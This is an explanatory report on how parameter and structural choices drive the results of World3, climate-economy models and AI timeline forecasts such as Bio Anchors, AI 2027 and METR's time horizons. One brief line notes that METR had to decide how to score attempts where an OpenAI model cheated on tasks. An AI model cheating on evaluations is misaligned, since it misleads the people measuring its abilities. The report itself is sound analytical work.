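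The published combinations varied three parameters: the capital needed to produce a unit of output, the average lifetime of that capital, and the share of output that people consume. One combination moved all three in the direction that slows industrial growth, and another moved them the opposite way. Changes of 10% have a large effect because the three parameters jointly set a growth rate. In the standard run, one dollar of yearly output requires three dollars of capital, capital lasts 14 years, and 43% of output goes to consumption. If agriculture and services take another 22%, the remaining 35% is reinvested and adds 11.7% to the capital stock each year. Wear removes 7.1%, so capital grows by about 4.5% a year. If the capital needed per unit of output and the share consumed each rise by 10%, and capital's lifetime falls by 10%, additions fall to 9.3%, wear rises to 7.9%, and growth drops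 to 1.4%. Moving all three by 10% the other way raises growth to about 8%.

Growth is the difference between two larger numbers, so a small change in three inputs causes a large change in the quantity that drives the model. The result contradicts the statement that numerical changes do not alter the basic mode of behaviour. It weakens the book's advice less, because slower growth of industrial capital is a mild form of what the book recommends.

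Heath and colleagues measured this sensitivity over the whole range of inputs by running World3 a million times with random values for all the parameters. World population varied widely, with a standard deviation that reached about 1.5 billion in a model whose standard run peaks at about 7 billion. Yet they judge that more than 95% of the runs follow nearly the same shape, rising and then falling. Of 100 population paths they plotted, two rose slowly through the entire period.

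Their finding is compatible with Vermeulen and de Jongh's because the two studies chose parameter values differently. Heath and colleagues drew each parameter independently. If three parameters each have a standard deviation of 10%, all three will be at least 10% off in the helpful direction in only about one run in 250. Vermeulen and de Jongh searched for such combinations and changed the values partway through the simulation, after growth had begun. Their study shows that an escape exists close to the central settings, but random errors seldom produced it in the million runs.

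The 95% figure still deserves caution. Heath and colleagues infer it from the similar shape of the percentile lines, but a percentile line does not trace a single run, because different runs can lie on it in different years. Where data were missing, they assigned spreads of up to 20%, which they call essentially arbitrary. They also kept every parameter fixed throughout each run, so no simulated society changes its policies. Most importantly, all one million runs used the same equations. Heath and colleagues note that World3 has no explicit renewable resource and is therefore nearly guaranteed to collapse, and they suspect that such simplifications could cause larger errors than the parameters do.

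### What fifty years of data can decide

A hindcast runs a model over a past period and compares the results with what happened. Forrester tested World2 this way on the years 1900 to 1970. Researchers can now also compare World3's results with what happened in the half century after it was built.

The model's projections agree fairly well with the record. Heath and colleagues found that food and industrial output per person since 1970 had followed the standard run closely, with output lately rising above it. Birth and death rates were both lower than projected. These errors partly cancelled, and the model's population was about 11% too low. A much larger fraction of resources remained than projected. Gaya Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) compared several World3 scenarios with the record. The two closest were a run with doubled resources, which ends in collapse through pollution,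 and one with rapid technological progress, which ends in a moderate decline. She noted that the scenarios had hardly begun to diverge.

That last observation limits what we can conclude from the fit. We can compare the growth equation from the start of this report, with g at 0.1 and k at 0, to a version with the extra factor (1 − A/500), which makes growth level off. After 20 years, A is 7.4 in the first and 7.3 in the second. After 30 years the values are 20.1 and 19.3, a gap that ordinary measurement error could hide, but after 69 years they are about 990 and 330. A researcher with only the first 30 years of data would find that both theories fit, and could improve the fit by adjusting g slightly. Heath and colleagues make the same point about World3, noting that an exponential curve would also match the record for population and output, even though it never turns down.

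Recalibration, which adjusts a model's parameters to fit data better, has the same limitation. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel (2023) fitted the 2005 version of World3 to data on world development. The improved run still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, although most peaks are higher and come a few years later. Among the parameters that changed most was the lifetime of industrial capital, one of the three that Vermeulen and de Jongh had varied. The result shows that better-fitting parameters do not prevent economic collapse in World3, but it cannot test the equations that Boyd and the Sussex group had disputed, because Nebel kept them.

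The newest recalibration is more informative because it also reports where the model fits badly. *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) fits 54 constants at once to 22 historical series from 1960 to 2020. Starting the search from the original constants gave an error score of 0.826, and trying fifteen other starting points lowered the best score only to 0.803. The searches found several local optima, which are settings where any small adjustment makes the fit worse. Fourteen of the 22 series describe population, so a good overall score mostly means that the model gets births, deaths and ages right.

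Several of World3's failures bear on its theory. After 2000, output per person grew faster than the model can reproduce. Costa-Alves and colleagues attribute this to its fixed ratio of capital to output, which leaves it with no productivity growth of its own. The model also has a single stock of resources that can only shrink, whereas proved reserves grew over the period because discoveries outpaced extraction. The researchers therefore had to leave resources out of the fit and set the starting stock directly from the reserve data. Technological optimists had said the equations were wrong about both productivity and resources. The failures do not show that the optimists' own equations would hold for another century, and proved reserves do not include everything in the ground.

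Costa-Alves and colleagues could not estimate how strongly pollution raises the death rate, because pollution in the model has not yet reached the level at which the effect begins. *Limits* set the curve relating the two by judgement in 1972, and fifty more years of observations have not been enough to estimate it. The curve contributes to collapse in the runs with plentiful resources. The data series used for the comparison was also a poor match, since it tracked carbon dioxide, while pollution in World3 represents long-lived toxic chemicals.

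Researchers can therefore use a hindcast to reject a theory whose simulated path already departs from the historical record, or to find a missing mechanism, as happened with productivity. When theories agree about the past but differ over a feedback loop that has not yet started to act, a hindcast cannot distinguish them, so researchers need evidence about the loop itself, such as studies of how particular pollutants affect health.

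### Six climate models and three uncertain numbers

William Nordhaus was one of the economists who attacked World2, in a 1973 article subtitled *Measurement Without Data*. He later built DICE, among the first models to join a simple economy to a simple climate. Such models, called integrated assessment models, calculate emissions from economic activity and warming from emissions, and many also estimate the damage that warming does. There are now dozens of them, so we can extend the question about World3 to the whole field and ask whether more of the uncertainty comes from the numbers in a model or from the choice of model.

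Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) compared six well-known climate-economy models in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*. They chose three uncertain quantities that every model needs: population growth, productivity growth, and climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Each team ran its model over the same grid of values for these quantities. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each model's results and applied the same probability distributions for the three inputs to all six formulas. This let them compare how much results varied within each model as the inputs changed with how much they varied between models given identical inputs.

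Results varied more within the models than between them. Gillingham and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about parameters matters more than uncertainty about model structure for outcomes including carbon dioxide concentrations, temperature and economic damage. On this evidence, uncertainty about productivity growth affects forecasts of the temperature in 2100 more than the choice among the six models does.

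Six years later, a much larger set of estimates supported the opposite conclusion. *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon Due to Structural Model Variation and Uncertainties* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 published estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies. The social cost of carbon is the money value of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Excluding extreme values, the estimates averaged $132 a tonne. Much of the variation was associated with structural choices, including how a study represents the Earth system, whether it gives more weight to losses suffered by the poor, and whether it treats climate damage as persistent.

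Moore and colleagues also surveyed the researchers who wrote those studies, who generally thought that the literature underestimated the cost, partly because too few studies included such features. They then trained a statistical model on the published estimates and used it to predict the results for the mix of structures and discount rates that the experts favoured. The average rose to $283, with 90% of values between $32 and $874. That estimate depends on expert opinion about which structures are right. Studies that add a new feature may also be easier to publish when the feature changes the result, which would exaggerate the influence of structure in the sample.

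### Why the two results can both be right

The equation that determines whether climate damage persists can greatly change a model's projections. For example, two theories might describe an economy that would grow at 2% a year without warming. In the first, warming removes 0.5% of each year's output but doesn't affect the next year's growth. In the second, it lowers the growth rate by half a percentage point. After one year, the two economies are practically the same size. After 80 years, the first is still 0.5% smaller than it would have been without warming, while the second is about 32% smaller. To get the second result from the first theory, a modeller would have to raise the yearly loss from 0.5% to about 32%, which isn't plausible.

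DICE and most models of its generation used the milder equation, in which damage is a fraction of current output. Gillingham and colleagues could measure only the differences among their six models, so an assumption shared by all six added nothing to the spread between them, however doubtful it was. Three of the six, DICE, MERGE and WITCH, are built on the same theory of optimal economic growth.

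Suppose four teams each program the growth equation with k at 0 and differ only in the length of their time steps. With g at 0.1, A takes between 69 and 73 years to reach 1,000, depending on the team's model. Raising g from 0.05 to 0.15 shortens the time from 138 years to 46. The teams would correctly conclude that g matters far more than the choice among their models. That conclusion would no longer hold if a fifth team joined with the equation that levels off at 500, because A would never reach 1,000 in its model at any value of g.

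Comparing existing models thus gives something like a lower limit on structural uncertainty, and that limit is low if the models share a theory. World2 and World3 are an extreme case. The Meadows team found that none of its alterations made any major difference to Forrester's crisis forecasts, but this only weakly supported the forecasts, because the team had kept his feedback loops. Philosophers of science still debate how far agreement between more independent models counts as evidence.

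The two climate studies also differ in what they measured. Gillingham and colleagues chose three parameters known to be very uncertain, and their comparison depends on the ranges they gave those parameters, as in any sensitivity ranking. Moore and colleagues looked at a single output that adds up damage over centuries, so small differences between equations have more time to grow than they do for temperature in 2100.

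Modellers sometimes try to represent a doubtful theory by widening the range of a parameter. Steinmann (2018), in *Behavior-Based Scenario Discovery*, calls this established practice in exploratory modelling and criticises it for failing to separate uncertainty that research could reduce from uncertainty that it could not. The example of persistent damage suggests a more basic problem: changing a parameter cannot replace an equation that behaves differently over time.

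Adding models built on other principles is a more direct remedy. Moallemi, Eker and colleagues (2022), in *Early systems change necessary for catalyzing long-term sustainability in a post-2030 agenda*, used FeliX, a system dynamics model of the global economy and environment. Unlike most integrated assessment models, FeliX neither calculates the cheapest course of action nor assumes that markets balance supply and demand. Given the same five storylines about the century, its 50,000 runs often produced different quantities from the established models, and sometimes paths of a different shape. In one storyline, fossil fuel production fell sooner, mainly because the modellers had made bolder assumptions about energy costs. Another team could copy those assumptions into its own model. In a greener storyline, people ate less meat and farms needed less land, because FeliX simulates how diets spread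 through a population. A model that has diets set in advance would need new equations to reproduce that result from the same cause.

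## What forecasts of AI timelines depend on

Since 2020, several groups have used simulation models to estimate when AI systems will be able to take over the work of programmers, researchers or most other professionals. Each model tracks a measure of AI capability over time and estimates when it will cross a threshold. Forecasters have to choose the measure, the threshold and the shape of the curve from today's value to the threshold. They have argued most about the shape of the curve.

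### Dates from computing power

An AI model's training compute is the total number of calculations used to train it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much training compute a system would need to match the human brain, and when somebody could afford that much. It used these estimates to forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. The median date was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the write-up of a later forecasting model. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide to the draft, suggests that few people had read all 200-odd pages of Cotra's report or knew its assumptions.

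The forecast date of an AI milestone depends on how fast developers' spending rises, how fast the price of a calculation falls, and how fast better algorithms reduce the number of calculations needed. Multiplying these three rates gives the growth of effective compute, which is the training compute that the methods of some fixed year would need for the same performance. Suppose the milestone requires ten billion times the effective compute of today's largest training run. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, the wait is ln(10^10)/ln(4), or about 17 years. If it grows tenfold a year, the wait is 10 years. An error of a factor of ten in the requirement moves the date by 1.7 years at fourfold growth and by one year at tenfold growth. Cotra's report spread the requirement over roughly twenty factors of ten, which would take 33 years to cross at fourfold growth.

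The blogger nostalgebraist objected that a few assumptions determine the answer in a model like this, and the rest of the model hardly matters. In Cotra's case, the main assumption would be how long Moore's law, the steady fall in the price of computing, continues. A defender of the report replied with its own figures. Increasing computing power about a thousandfold raises the report's probability of transformative AI from 34% to 52%, and a further ten-thousandfold increase raises it to 78%. These gains are roughly proportional to each step's share of the range, which spans twenty factors of ten. The figures show that the model isn't erratic, but they also partly support nostalgebraist's objection, because if probability rises steadily with computing power, the forecast largely restates a judgement about how far computing power will grow, spread over a range that nobody can measure. *A comment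 on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects more mildly, questioning whether the model should narrow anyone's uncertainty much while acknowledging that Cotra claimed little for it and ran a sensitivity analysis.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model sets the compute requirement the way Cotra does and adds a feedback loop. It divides AI research into many tasks and assumes AI can do 20% of them at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher one. Between those levels, AI does a growing share of the research, so software improves faster and effective compute rises further. GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, works much the same way. Davidson's settings gave 2040 for AI that can do almost everything people can, and GATE's median settings give 2034.

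Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, a website for Davidson's model, includes an ensemble of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters. A second ensemble differs only in the distribution for the compute needed to automate all tasks, presumably because users disagree so much about it. The site also ranks the parameters by importance, though Epoch AI calls this analysis superficial.

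Later data corrected a different input, the yearly growth of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that in 2025 John Crox compared Cotra's and Davidson's estimates of this growth with figures for the years since 2020 and found both too low. With updated growth rates, Davidson's model gives a median date in the late 2020s or early 2030s. The update moved the date by about ten years without any change to the theory.

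### Time horizons

Estimates of what a brain computes are a weak basis for dates, so recent forecasters have mostly extrapolated test results. The usual source is METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR gives AI models tasks in programming and research, and compares each model's success with the time that skilled people take over the same tasks. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the fitted curve for each AI model is equivalent to

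p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the company Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon only a little over one.

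The hours in a 12-hour time horizon measure the human labour in a task, not how long an AI can work unattended. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns against confusing the two and says that many people overstate the precision of the figures.

In METR's first data, which ran from 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. A forecaster turns such a trend into a date by specifying the horizon that a milestone requires and counting the doublings needed to reach it.

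### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 with technical appendices, is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. In a separate timelines forecast, Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. This is an AI that programs as well as an AI company's best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply.

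The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months. Lifland put the required horizon at ten working years, about 20,000 hours, and Jurkovic put it at a month and a half. They gave roughly equal weight to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, and what they called superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

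The number of doublings, n, is the base-2 logarithm of the required horizon divided by the starting one. With a constant doubling time T, the wait is nT. If each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the last, the wait is

T·[1 − (1 − α)^n]/α

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero and the wait approaches T/α. If T is 4.5 months and α is 0.1, infinitely many doublings finish within 45 months. This is the same growth equation as before, dA/dt = g·A^(1+k), with k about 0.15.

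| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Months, constant doublings | Months, each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (1.5 working months) | 10.0 | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 20,000 hours | 52.1 | 234 | 45 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. That difference moves the forecast by more than two years if every doubling of task length takes the same time, and by about eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. Lowering the starting task length by a factor of sixty billion, to 15 nanoseconds, adds 161 months with constant doubling times and 8 months with shrinking ones. With shrinking times, an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach ten-year projects in under four years.

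When each doubling takes less time than the last, the date therefore depends almost entirely on T and α. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 51 months if α is 5% and 28 months if α is 15%. The original simulation drew T from a wide range but held α at 10% in every superexponential run. Keeping such an influential setting fixed across an ensemble will make the forecast look more certain than it is.

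A Reddit user found this behaviour by rerunning the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035 because the ensemble also contained runs in which doubling times stayed constant or lengthened. Lifland accepted that the implementation was crude, but said he would have thought a strong superexponential much less likely if horizons were that short. The choice of curve therefore in effect depended on the present horizon. That is a reasonable defence of the forecast for 2025, but it also means that users couldn't safely change the starting value alone, although the code allowed it.

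### titotal's critique and the replies

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, is the longest criticism of the forecast. Part of it examines the reasons for expecting doubling times to shorten. One reason was that companies had begun releasing their models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that, if so, the early models were older than their release dates suggest, and progress has been slower than it looks. Lifland dropped that argument. A second reason was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might require fewer new skills than going from hour-long to week-long ones, but the forecast supported this with intuition and no data. A third was that METR's horizons had grown faster in 2024 and 2025, but that could equally be a one-time gain or the start of a steady, faster exponential.

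A second group of objections concerned AI's help with AI research. On each simulated day, the program multiplied progress by a factor that started at about 1.1 and rose as the milestone approached, so even the runs labelled exponential grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was 3% to 30%. Another critic argued that these two sources of acceleration largely determined the headline date and that the authors had used the same recent speed-up to justify both.

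Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their second method, which begins with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. It estimates when AI will reach a score of 1.5, their estimate of the best human performance, by extrapolating with an S-shaped curve that levels off at an assumed ceiling of 2.0. They reported that moving the ceiling between 1.75 and 2.25 barely changed the forecast. But every ceiling in that range is above 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, the curve would never reach the milestone. titotal also found that the code didn't use the fitted curve. The forecasters had entered the date directly, and Lifland explained that the fit had only informed their estimates.

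Curves that fit the data about equally well can also give very different forecasts. titotal fitted two such curves, each with three parameters, to only 11 data points. By 2030, one reaches an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves then show how far a plausible story can move the forecast date.

| Assumed curve | Date at Jurkovic's threshold | Date at Lifland's threshold |
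|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with help from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Constant doublings at the 2024–2025 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| A gently accelerating curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Constant doublings at the long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

The dates vary by at most four years across a row but range from 2026 to never down a column. titotal endorses none of the six, and some fit only if one ignores inconvenient data points. The first has already failed, since no superhuman coder had arrived by mid-2026.

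Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding errors. They agreed that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" didn't show a typical run of their model, and promised to clarify that the exponential case wasn't purely exponential. titotal withdrew a charge of falsehood after finding a supposedly missing parameter in one of the forecast's tables. Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't change their position on the central question. They argued that a forecast has to include important effects even where data are lacking, that the case for assuming that doubling times shorten gets stronger at long horizons, and that theirs was still the best timelines model available. The best available model is worth publishing for others to criticize, but its dates may still deserve little confidence.

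A revised version, which Lifland had prepared in May 2025, let α vary and allowed the superexponential growth to begin later. His median became about two years later, 2029 or 2030 depending on the method. The revised model still gave a roughly 25 to 40% chance that a superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2027. Someone certain that doublings don't get shorter on their own would get a much lower figure from the same model, though still above 10% if they kept its other assumptions.

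### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the AI 2027 model with a larger one that divides the future into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace an AI company's entire programming staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which also matches the best human researchers at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results, skills the group calls research taste. In the third, AI systems improve themselves towards superintelligence. Whether progress accelerates during that stage is a separate question.

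The horizon trend still dates the first milestone, but by a less direct route. The model first converts METR's trend over time into a relation between horizon and effective compute. Extending that relation to the required horizon gives the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs. The model then simulates how fast effective compute grows, as the product of training compute and software efficiency, S. Efficiency changes according to

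dS/dt = R·S^(1−d)

R is research effort, which combines research taste with the rate at which a company can run experiments, and d measures how much harder improvements get as software gets better. Dividing by S gives a percentage growth rate of R/S^d. If d is above zero and R already grows at a steady rate, a one-time doubling of R raises the growth rate of efficiency for a while before it returns to its old path.

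The AI 2027 model implicitly set d to zero, which meant that if AI made research twice as productive, software would improve twice as fast forever. The authors hadn't noticed this assumption. Nobody could have found the mistake by varying the model's parameters, because d wasn't one of them.

With Lifland's median parameters, the old horizon model forecasts a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and in September 2028 on the exponential one. The new model forecasts one in December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* breaks down the five-year gap between the earliest and latest dates as follows.

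| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments require compute as well as labour | 1 year |

Three of the five years come from the equations, including the missing d and a bug in how the old program calculated AI's help between the present and the milestone. About 0.6 years come from observed progress, as 80% horizons grew more slowly than the old parameters had implied. The split is approximate, and because the changes interact, making them in a different order would probably give a different split.

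The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the horizon trend. Kokotajlo's median parameters give an Automated Coder in 2029. When he made horizon growth exponential and kept everything else fixed, the date moved to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, even exponential growth gave 2030. One of the model's developers started from the website's initial settings, made each doubling only 1% easier than the last, and got an Automated Coder in January 2040.

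The required horizon also matters again if the curve is close to exponential. Kokotajlo initially required a horizon of three years. Lifland required about 125 years, to account for skills that METR's tidy test problems leave out. The difference is 5.4 doublings, which take over two years at five months each but only a few months if doublings have already become very short.

Kokotajlo defends the superexponential on theoretical grounds. He expects that an AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of any length. He interprets this as an infinite horizon, which an exponential never reaches. The AI 2027 forecasters had raised a problem with an earlier version of this argument. METR scores an AI's own rate of success rather than its success relative to people, so an AI that fails more often on longer tasks always has a finite horizon. titotal remarked that the earlier version was the forecasters'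 only argument for a curve that reaches infinity, and that they weren't willing to endorse it. Even if Kokotajlo is right about where the curve ends, that doesn't show it is already bending. He leans towards a different explanation for the recent speed-up, a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that companies can't sustain.

The forecast's sensitivity analysis gives a similar result. According to a reader who went through it with the authors, the time until an Automated Coder is very sensitive to how superexponential the horizon trend is, the present doubling time, and the required horizon. The time from there to superintelligence depends most on how fast AI's research taste improves.

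METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much of the AI Futures Model's complexity is necessary. Its sensitivity analysis sets one parameter at a time to various values and draws all the others at random, so the results don't depend on a single set of baseline values. Two parameters delay the median date the most: the difficulty of further software improvement, which is the counterpart of d, and how slowly automation spreads as effective compute rises. The rest have modest effects. The note concludes that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. That answers the complaint that the model has too many parts, but both models assume that automation follows effective compute, so their agreement doesn't test that assumption.

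### The measurements rest on choices too

A horizon is estimated by a statistical model with its own settings, not observed directly. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less. METR then tried other defensible modeling choices, and the table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

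| Method | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| All tasks, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks, with the same correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Leaving out the public tasks makes a difference mainly because they include RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on those problems, and METR thinks the scores are genuine. A handful of tasks can have a large effect on the result. METR considers the choice of tasks the biggest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

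Task lengths need correcting because human testers' times and researchers' estimates vary. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by human testers fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. With this much noise, the tasks listed as longest are likely to have overestimated lengths, which inflates the horizons of the best AI models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced the current set of 228 tasks, reports that only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours have measured human times. The size of the correction is very uncertain, and METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

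A lower starting point affects a forecast less than a slower trend does. Lowering the starting horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes removes 1.2 doublings, which adds about five months if each doubling takes 4.5 months. But suppose the horizon of the best AI models had doubled six times in two years, and a correction lowered only the latest model's horizon by 36%. The trend would then show 5.4 doublings, so the doubling time would rise from 4 months to 4.5. The models would reach a horizon ten doublings above the original value almost eight months later, and the lower start would account for only three of those months. Such a correction also reduces the trend's upward bend, which is the evidence for superexponential growth.

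The choice of curve used to estimate a model's time horizon can determine whether AI appears ahead of a forecast or behind it. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, AI 2027's parameters give 95 minutes after a year if the doubling time stays constant and 115 minutes if it shrinks, not counting any speedup from AI assistance. About a year after the starting point, METR's standard curve gave Opus 4.6 roughly 70 minutes. But METR found that other reasonable curves can double a recent model's 80% horizon, which would put Opus 4.6 at about 140 minutes. A fair comparison would also recalculate the starting value with the same curve, and that value might rise too.

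Most of METR's alternatives to its standard curve lower the 50% horizon and raise the 80% horizon. The standard curve assumes near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on those tasks make the whole fitted curve too flat. The AI Futures Project's models used 80% horizons, which are especially hard to estimate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, reaches the conclusion in its title, and its author thinks estimates of 80% horizons depend largely on prior assumptions.

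METR also has to decide what counts as success. It gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, depending on how it scored attempts where the model cheated.

### The forecasts of 2026

The forecasts moved earlier again in early 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The first reason it lists is the switch to METR's new set of tasks. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months per doubling, so this judgement could explain up to a third of the shift in his median.

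In August 2026 the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its reliance on horizons had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagreed strongly about the shape of the trend. The group added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires. It can extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue or, as it prefers, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

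A simplified version of the uplift method has three parameters. It assumes that uplift minus one, the extra speed that AI provides, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings. The table changes one parameter at a time, using other values from the update.

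| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |

The required uplift, which nobody can observe yet, has little effect on the forecast. The widest spread comes from present uplift, which researchers can study now but have trouble measuring. The value of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. The value of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that METR considers biased downwards, because people who expected AI to be useful were less willing to take part. Better measurements of present uplift would narrow the forecast more than further argument about the required uplift, but they couldn't confirm the method's structural assumption that the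 extra speed will keep growing exponentially.

All three methods gave similar dates for an Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The AI Futures Project cautions that its authors might have unconsciously chosen parameters to suit their existing views. They tried to set the parameters before looking at the results, though Lifland had seen those of the simplified uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. The methods are also not fully independent. Each estimates only the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the same simulation of compute, staff and software then turns that estimate into a date, so an error in the simulation would shift all three dates together.

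As a further check, the group compared real events with the AI 2027 story and estimated that they were moving at 70 to 90% of the story's speed. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in the middle of 2027. Kokotajlo also considered 60% possible, which would move the arrival to early 2028. This method assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the story's speed.

The authors also adjust the model's output by hand. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. In August, his colleague Brendan lowered the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

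The August update also specifies that the dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The group's earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such delays, but some of the authors had assumed they didn't.

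## Thresholds between kinds of future: the case of explosive growth

Most settings in the AI forecasts only change when an outcome happens. A threshold is a value of a setting at which the kind of outcome changes, not only its size or date. Growth models have a well-known threshold between growth that slows down and growth that keeps speeding up. Economists and AI forecasters disagree about which side of it AI research will fall on once AI does most of the research.

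### The threshold in the small growth model

In the equation dA/dt = g·A^(1+k), the threshold is at k = 0. If A starts at 1, the solution for any other k is

A(t) = (1 − k·g·t)^(−1/k)

When k is negative, A grows as a power of time. With g at 0.1 and k at −0.1, the percentage growth rate falls from 10% to 1% over nine centuries. When k is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero at time 1/(k·g), and A becomes infinite. With g still at 0.1 and k at 0.1, this takes 100 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the point where A becomes infinite a singularity.

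| k (with g = 0.1) | A reaches 1,000 | A reaches a trillion | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 100 years | 1,485 years | Growth rate falls towards zero |
| −0.001 | 69.3 years | 280 years | Growth rate falls towards zero |
| 0 | 69.1 years | 276 years | Growth stays at 10% a year |
| 0.001 | 68.8 years | 273 years | Infinite after 10,000 years |
| 0.1 | 50 years | 94 years | Infinite after 100 years |

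A threshold is different from high sensitivity. Moving k from −0.001 to 0.001 crosses the threshold, yet A reaches 1,000 only half a year sooner. Halving g doubles every date in the table without crossing a threshold. An analyst who ranked settings by how much they change the date when A reaches 1,000 could miss the threshold.

Analysts can also create thresholds through their choice of cut-off. If they classify futures by whether A reaches 1,000 within 75 years, the threshold is at a k of about −0.024. Changing the 75 years moves this threshold but not the one at zero.

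People also often use "threshold" to mean a tipping point, a level that some variable passes during a run, after which the run changes course even though the settings stay the same. Chaos is a separate phenomenon in which two runs with identical settings and almost identical starting values drift apart until one no longer helps predict the other, though both may belong to the same kind of outcome.

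### Diminishing returns to research

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, so that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. The argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Economists usually represent that difficulty with a model of ideas published by Charles Jones in 1995, which in its application to AI reads

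dS/dt = S^(1−b)·R^a

S is software efficiency and R is research effort, as in the AI Futures Model, but b replaces d as the measure of how much harder improvements get. The exponent a is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

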